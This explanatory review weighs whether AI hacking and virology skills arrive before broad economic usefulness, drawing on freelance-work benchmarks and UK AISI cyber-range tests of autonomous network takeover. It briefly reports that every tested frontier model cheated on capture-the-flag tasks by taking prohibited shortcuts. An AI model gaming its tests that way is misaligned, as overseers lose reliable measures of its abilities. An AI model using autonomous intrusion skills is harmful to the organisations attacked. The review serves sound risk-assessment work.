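# Evidence that dangerous AI capabilities precede broad economic usefulness

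## What is claimed and what the words mean

People in AI safety often claim that AI models will acquire dangerous skills before they become useful across the economy. On this view, a model could match a specialist at hacking, or at advising on work with dangerous viruses, while still failing at most paid work. If this is right, a government that waits until AI affects employment figures to prepare for AI-assisted attacks will be too late.

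Two results from 2025 make the claim plausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best of six AI systems produced acceptable work on 2.5% of 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed.

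At the time, o3 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available. Manus, the system that did best on the freelance projects, is an agent, meaning a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. If someone asks for a sales chart, an agent can open the spreadsheet, draw the chart and save the file, whereas a plain chatbot would reply with advice on making one.

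A dangerous capability is a skill that could contribute to mass harm if it is misused or left uncontrolled. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, work with dangerous biology, and AI research. Broad economic usefulness is the ability to do a large share of paid work, across many occupations, at a quality clients accept. The word "broad" matters because models were clearly useful for some things in 2025.

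### Three versions of the claim

"Danger comes first" can mean any of the following:

- A claim about tests: models pass expert-level tests of hazardous skills before they pass tests of general paid work.
- A claim about capacity: models can cause serious harm, or help someone cause it, before they can do most jobs.
- A claim about events: people observe serious harm from AI before they observe broad automation.

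The claim about tests is the easiest to check. It requires scores on both kinds of test for models of about the same date, with human professionals as the standard of comparison on each. The 2025 contrast comes close to this. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 rather than o3, an older model from the same company, and GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects. But the two tests differ in format as well as subject. The virology test consists of questions that graders can mark right or wrong, while a freelance project requires a finished product, such as an animation or a floor plan. Bengio and colleagues point out that models also pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which cover ordinary paid work. Much of the gap between hazardous and ordinary skill disappears when exams are compared with other exams.

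Test scores are only a start in assessing the claim about capacity, because tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or its risk in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". One way to narrow it is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI help than with ordinary resources such as web search. Uplift can be negative. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up.

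Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI models help people make real biological weapons, so they measure uplift on harmless stand-in tasks. The results up to the end of 2025 were mixed. Even a large uplift on a stand-in task would not show how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits an attacker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a test showing that a model can provide such help.

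Testing the claim about events requires incident records and labour statistics. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. They found no effect on overall employment, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. These findings appear consistent with the claim but don't establish it, because attackers can use AI without causing serious harm, and an incident counts as evidence only if the attackers would have done worse without the model.

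None of these claims implies the others. Models could have the capacity for mass harm for years with no catastrophe, because few people want to cause one and some of those who try will fail. Even if models learned to do most jobs before they became capable of mass harm, the harm could still come before broad automation if firms were slow to use them.

### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a standardised test used to compare models. Its scores mean little without an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same tasks, which can be lower than a newcomer would guess. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's documentation of its model, uses the 107 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that don't require images. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions. A model is at expert level if it scores at least as high as the specialists who took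 the test, so a model that answered a quarter of these questions correctly would qualify. That wouldn't mean it could do a virologist's job, most of which does not consist of answering questions.

The virology test also illustrates dual use, which means that people can use the same knowledge or technology for good or harm. According to the same report, the test covers practical laboratory troubleshooting "with potential dual-use relevance" and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Vaccine developers need that kind of help too, and laboratories pay people to give it. A model that does well on the test has therefore shown a skill that is both hazardous and useful. This is consistent with the claim that danger comes first only because the claim compares hazardous skill with *broad* usefulness.

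Benchmarks can also become saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used text benchmarks, defines as no longer reliably distinguishing the best models. If three leading models all score between 97% and 99%, a fourth could be far more capable and score barely higher. Saturation is not always a defect, since on a valid test it means that models have more or less solved the task. But a saturated test of a hazardous skill can show only when models passed the experts, not how much they have improved since. Tests that every model fails also hide differences between models. Mazeika and colleagues addressed this by also having evaluators compare pairs of AI submissions, which revealed steady progress that the near-zero completion rates hid.

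A score measures a whole set-up, including the model and the software around it. This software, often called a scaffold, determines what tools the model has and how it uses them. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects with a command-line scaffold and 0.8% with one that had it operate a computer through the screen. With 240 projects, that is about four successes against two, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of how scaffolds can affect scores than as a measurement of the effect.

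The number of attempts can matter more than the tools. If a model solves a task on one try in ten and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The relevant figure depends on the use. It is roughly 88% for an intruder who can keep trying unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, but 10% for a client who wants one good logo by a deadline.

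The remaining variable is how much computation a model can use before it answers. Many models do better when they can use more of it on intermediate steps, a technique called inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues show one model, s1, improving substantially on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when only the amount of computation was increased. They add that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to prove that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. A low score on a test of a hazardous skill is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a better set-up might raise the score. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data.

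### Why a model can be expert at one thing and hopeless at the next

Researchers call AI capabilities "jagged" because a model that can do hard tasks in a field may still fail at easy ones, contrary to what people tend to assume. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent at some tasks and highly error-prone at others, with no clear sign to the user of which are which. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

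*AwarenessBench* (2026) measured this unevenness by testing language models and three groups of people on a range of cognitive functions, including reasoning about oneself. The best model beat all three groups on nine of the 13 functions. Yet a model's scores on different functions spanned 45.27 points on average, while a human group's spanned only 9.44. Averaging may explain part of that difference, since a group's mean hides the uneven profiles of its members, but the gap is probably too large for averaging to explain all of it.

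Several causes are fairly well understood. Models learn from examples, which are more plentiful for some subjects than for others. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Developers also train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming. A computer can run tests on a program, but no such check exists for whether a brochure looks professional. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks with checkable answers and what it does on open-ended ones.

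Task length is another cause. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will finish a twenty-step job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real agents recover from some errors, so this calculation understates their success rate, but they still fail more often on longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a human just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 25 minutes.

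Jaggedness makes it likely that some hazardous skill will come early, so a single early hazardous skill is weaker evidence for the claim than it sounds. Broad usefulness requires a large share of all skills to reach a professional standard, while danger may require only one. Suppose that a long list of skills reaches expert level in random order, and that three of them are hazardous. The chance that at least one of the three falls in the first half of the list is 1 − (½)³, or seven in eight, even though danger and early arrival are unrelated. The chance that all three do is only one in eight. Early results in hacking, biology and AI research together would therefore be stronger evidence than a spectacular result in any one of them. But the chance of all three coming early by luck is higher than one in eight if some of the skills improve together, as hacking and AI research probably do because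 both draw on programming.

### Two expectations about what comes first

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the plainest version of the argument for early danger. It argues against tying catastrophic risk to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do almost everything humans can. Nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, and the bar sounds remote, so people who doubt that it is coming tend to dismiss the risks too. But according to the essay, many of those risks don't depend on generality. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model with strong biological skills, and doesn't need it to be good at unrelated work. Damaging cyberattacks don't require a general system either. Since AI progress so far has been uneven across skills, the essay concludes that the first dangers to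 whole societies should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. The exception is loss of control over AI, which the essay does tie to AGI. It also takes up a suggestion from Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, that people should think about "timelines till things get crazy" instead of timelines to AGI.

This is a good argument against waiting for AGI, but it doesn't show whether danger or usefulness will come first. Danger could come first because it does not require generality, but whether it does depends on which skills arrive early. The attacker in the biological example is already an expert, so the capacity for harm comes partly from the person, and what matters is how much the model adds. The essay also mentions that AI's language abilities have upended the job market for translators. This early economic effect of a narrow skill suggests that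 usefulness, like danger, can arrive one field at a time. Transformer can fairly claim that a narrow danger may precede *broad* usefulness, and this version of the claim can be tested against the evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues, who are founding a research organisation to study what holds back AI's effects on society, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the models. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

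Their position bears most directly on the claim about events. If they are right, broad automation will come late even when the models are good enough for it, which leaves more time for some harm to come first. This doesn't mean harm will come early, since attackers' organisations may also be slow.

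## How much paid work AI systems can do

Any claim about whether danger or usefulness comes first needs a measure of usefulness, and different measures give different results. In October 2025, when the top score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of freelance projects, was 2.5%, Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. By November 2026, the best model could do about two in five of the RLI projects. Models had been beating professionals at self-contained office tasks since at least February of that year, but as of June the effect on total US employment was still small.

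The RLI comes closest to testing whether a client would accept an AI's work, because most of its projects are real commissions.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the RLI with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that wouldn't suit a standard test. They excluded local photography because it is physical, search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web viewer. They also left out work that requires teamwork or dealing with the client, as tutoring does.

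Mazeika and colleagues then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and paid an average of $41 apiece for samples of their past work. After cleaning these up and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, and all 240 together took over 6,000 hours.

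An agent receives the brief and the files and must submit a finished product. Three human evaluators compare each submission with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. An agent gets no partial credit for work that falls just short, and it cannot get client feedback and revise.

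In the 2025 tests, the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is only limited evidence that they judged well, because almost every submission deserved rejection, and evaluators who rejected everything would agree perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI submissions become more complex, so recent models' work is probably harder to judge than that of the first six.

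Most of the early rejections were probably not close calls. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The rare successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts, and they tended to be cheaper projects. The automation rate counts every project equally, however long it takes. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money.

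### Why evaluators reject work that looks good

By mid-2026 the failures were subtler. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (long, with pointed ends) instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent had to produce a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold, working from a reference photo and a table of specifications.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the ring designed by Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was much better than anything earlier models had made. But its prongs, the claws that hold the stone, were simple and rounded, which the Center considered low-effort and unprofessional. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs on a marquise-cut stone because its pointed ends chip easily, so a client who knew about rings would probably have noticed.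 A jeweller might still have found Fable 5's design a useful starting point, but the automation rate does not measure that.

Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator can catch this only by opening the 3D file.

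An RLI score from an automated judge can be two or three times too high. The Center built such a judge, an agent that opened both submissions in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned it on four earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. It ranked newer models in roughly the right order but accepted too many of their submissions. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where people accepted 8.3%. The Center attributes the excess to agents' lack of skill with professional software, which they need for judging submissions as well as for doing the work.

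### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores crept up until early 2026 and then rose quickly. The last column below converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Published | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
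| By November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| By November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last four scores appear in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model, which the company announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human evaluations, lists the same scores for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but that covers only the 218 of 240 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the first evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

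Part of the rise comes from better test conditions for the agents. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that agents in the original tests had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. Agents with a screen used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop, so they had to use weaker programs. Agents that worked from the command line relied on a separate model to generate video, so their videos had that model's faults, such as garbled text.

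By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one. It had also added a second agent that reviewed each submission as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

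But better conditions probably explain only a minority of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with the longer time limit and the fuller set of software. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all had the mid-2026 set-up, and Fable 5 did about twice as well as the next best. Its larger budget may have helped a little, although the Center chose the limits so that not too many projects would hit them.

The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on a score of 41.3% is about six percentage points either way. The gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project, so it doesn't show which model is better. Fable 5.2 may be capable of a higher score, because Anthropic ran it on the RLI at "high" effort but used a higher setting for one of the coding tests.

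Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is well above zero, but a client who gave it every project would still have to check all the results and reject most of them. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that even a score of 100% would not show that a system can do the kinds of remote work they left out.

### Why other tests give higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client, using a price list and international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

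APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its agents have to find what they need in a messy file system full of irrelevant documents. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham compared the three tests:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Mostly real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, made hard for models |
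| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Text and office files | Text |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People | People | AI with a checklist |
| Top score | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the 74% by beating the professional in 60% of comparisons and tying in 14%. It lost about a quarter of the time, so AI had already passed parity on this test.

Later GDPval results are harder to compare with human work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which ranks models only against one another, so its scores don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article from summer 2026, gives Anthropic's Opus 5 a score of 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, over 100 points ahead of Fable 5. On this kind of scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning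 about 64% of comparisons.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between GDPval and RLI results to the content and context of the tasks. Brand and Burnham suggest that RLI scores are low because the projects take people longer and because models are generally worse with images and sound than with text.

The first explanation, task length, now looks weak. The Center for AI Safety later grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals, and models did no worse on the long ones. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Task length does predict failure in programming, but apparently not across freelance work as a whole. Scores on the three tests are consistent with this, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle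 score.

The second explanation fits better. The RLI is skewed towards multimedia because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results, whereas GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at the result and interacting with it. In 2025, AI did well on only a few kinds of RLI work, including report writing, which resembles a GDPval task. So the RLI probably understates what AI can do across all remote work, and GDPval probably overstates it.

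Grading may add to the gap. RLI evaluators must judge work as a reasonable client would, but Brand and Burnham found little information on how either test got its experts to judge like paying customers, and superficial polish may sway them. Hindsight is also a small problem in GDPval, because about 5% of its tasks are set in the past, such as a forecast for the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can look up what happened.

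GDPval tasks and RLI projects are both self-contained, with the agent getting everything it needs at the start, so this feature doesn't explain why GDPval is easier. In most jobs, by contrast, people have to work out what the client wants, keep to company policy and deal with half-finished files. Self-contained projects are somewhat less artificial in the RLI, because freelancers usually work with little context anyway.

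For this reason, Brand and Burnham don't think high scores on any of the three would mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect something closer to what has happened in programming, where people delegate more of the work and spend more time planning it and checking the results. That would still be a large change, and would count as broad usefulness on any definition that doesn't require the AI to work alone.

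### Use, spending and jobs

People took up AI long before it could do most freelance projects. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In 2025, revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates, and global corporate investment in AI more than doubled.

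The same review estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or roughly $500 per US resident. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay, so companies' revenue doesn't include it. By this measure, AI was broadly useful when the top RLI score was still about 4%. But someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, and these figures don't show how much paid work AI can take over.

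Freelance marketplaces offer more direct evidence, since a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. Windfall Trust, writing when 2.5% was the top RLI score, thought the freelance market had changed little, but more recent data suggest otherwise. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Clients' choices also became harder to predict from freelancers' education, job history and ratings, and easier to predict from their hourly rates.

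Small jobs seem to have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites figures from the data firm Vollna showing that writing jobs fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Since postings overall fell by 19.1%, AI may not be the only cause.

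More than half of the RLI's projects cost less than $500, so they fall in the price range where Upwork was losing business. Yet the best agent at the time could do only about 4% of them. Huxiu attributes Upwork's loss to clients doing small jobs themselves with ChatGPT. A shop owner who can get a passable product description for almost nothing may not care that a professional would write a better one. AI can therefore take work from professionals without matching them, so it can have a real economic effect even when its automation rate is low.

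AI has also brought freelancers some larger projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found bigger budgets and more hours in AI-related work. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets in that study were about 52% higher than for similar postings, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

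US employment has fallen since ChatGPT's release among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to a June research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which tracks jobs with the research arm of ADP, a payroll company. Older workers and less exposed occupations show no such fall, so the change in total employment is small. The pattern remains when the researchers control for interest rates and remote work, or leave out the technology industry, so AI is a more likely cause. The pattern also grew stronger in the nine months after Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first reported it in 2025.

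Layoff announcements also suggest that AI has replaced only a small share of US workers. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, in which US companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The count misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, may include cuts that they blamed on AI but would have made anyway, and excludes any jobs that AI created. A loss of 100,000 jobs is less than 0.1% of the 148 million US jobs that OpenAI analysed in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

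OpenAI's analysis gives several reasons why changes in employment may lag behind what models can do. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need a human to be accountable, and some work requires physical presence. Lower costs can also increase demand so much that an industry hires more people even as each worker gets more done. Total employment could therefore stay flat for some time while the automation rate rises.

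## Hacking contests, simulated network attacks and recorded intrusions

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 could take over a simulated company network without human help in three out of ten attempts, but it did acceptable work on only 6.3% of the RLI's freelance projects. The dangerous capability may therefore have come before broad economic usefulness. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could take over a real company's network.

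The test came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has measured AI models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI gives models short puzzles that each test a particular skill, and longer exercises in which they must carry out a whole attack.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks, a format used in hacking contests. The solver must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A computer can check whether the string is right, and automatic checking also makes it easy to train models in mathematics and programming. This may be partly why models became good at hacking early.

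AISI has 96 of these tasks, in areas such as cryptography and web security, and sorts them by how much experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the number in each tier for the 70 tasks that it uses to compare new models with old ones:

| Tier | Experience typically needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
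| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models quickly progressed to harder tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they succeeded on apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by December 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

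"Expert-level" here describes the difficulty of the tasks. Without a human score for comparison, Mythos Preview's 73% doesn't show that it matched human experts. Few people are expert in both cryptography and web security, so 73% may be better than any one person would manage across all the tasks, but it may also be worse than a specialist would do in their own field. The set of expert-level tasks is also small, with only 34 even if all 26 tasks outside the table were at that level.

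Some of the successes may come from cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which took shortcuts or did things that the rules explicitly prohibited. When a model cheats, a captured flag is weaker evidence that it has the skill the task was meant to test. But a shortcut matters less if it would also work outside the test, because real attackers don't follow rules.

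### Simulated networks

A real intrusion takes many steps, and a model that can do each one might still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

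In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the industrial systems.

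Within weeks, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show reliably which model is better, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved. That improvement came without a new model release, so a company or government that tests a model only at launch could miss it.

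The amount of computation also limits the scores. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. An attempt of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. An attacker with more money could have let the model run longer.

Companies can monitor and restrict the use of models that run on their own computers, but not of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking, was about as good as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones and cost an estimated $46 per attempt. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per attempt but didn't get as far. The July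 result came too soon to show how quickly open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, suggests that the gap has stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released its weights in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

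### The cyber time horizon

AISI measures the rate of progress by calculating a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, since a model may be much faster or slower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method.

AISI measures the length of each capture-the-flag task by how long an expert would take to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and uses the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the models that were best when they came out.

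In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow about 2.8 times, to 45 minutes, at the slower rate and about 5.9 times, to 94 minutes, at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't estimate how much better because its tasks were too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. An 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so AISI can't estimate it for a model that almost never fails. It can conclude only that the model's horizon is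 longer than the tasks.

Without the token cap, the newest models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the cap also causes the published horizons to understate what models can do. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the cap probably makes progress look slower than it is.

The human times are another weak point, and AISI has few of them for the six longest tasks. If all the durations were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. But if only the long tasks were overestimated, say at ten hours when experts really take five, models that have just begun to solve them would appear to have improved more than they did, and the doubling time would come out too short.

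Still, the trend up to February doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI derives from another organisation's data on software tasks.

*The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that the latest models represent a sudden jump and says their performance is in line with long-term trends. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a programming benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved largely accurate. This is evidence that AI progress can be predictable, but it doesn't settle whether hacking ability improves predictably. A score near 87% has little room to jump, and AISI's hacking data show a break from the trend. In May it was unclear whether the break would last.

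### Adding defences

As of April 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and they did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes simulated attacks on a water facility and a government organisation by human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The testers got into both, but the water facility quickly noticed and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A model that could beat an undefended simulated network might have done well against the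 government organisation but badly against the water facility.

AISI went on to build harder ranges. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

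GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row rule out mere luck, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The cost was low. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, a weakly defended range, but the model failed on a better protected one. Critics were right that the early ranges made models look more dangerous than they were. Their objection is now much weaker, because OpenAI's next generation of models solved the harder range within months.

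Zero Energy is still easier than many real networks in some ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the fictional company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which members of the public could not do. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

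Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The lack of a security team in the test is probably the most important caveat, because the water facility was protected by someone who reacted. A 15-hour attack gives a team time to notice, though that won't help a team that ignores its alerts. The NCSC didn't wait for a test with defenders before arguing, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

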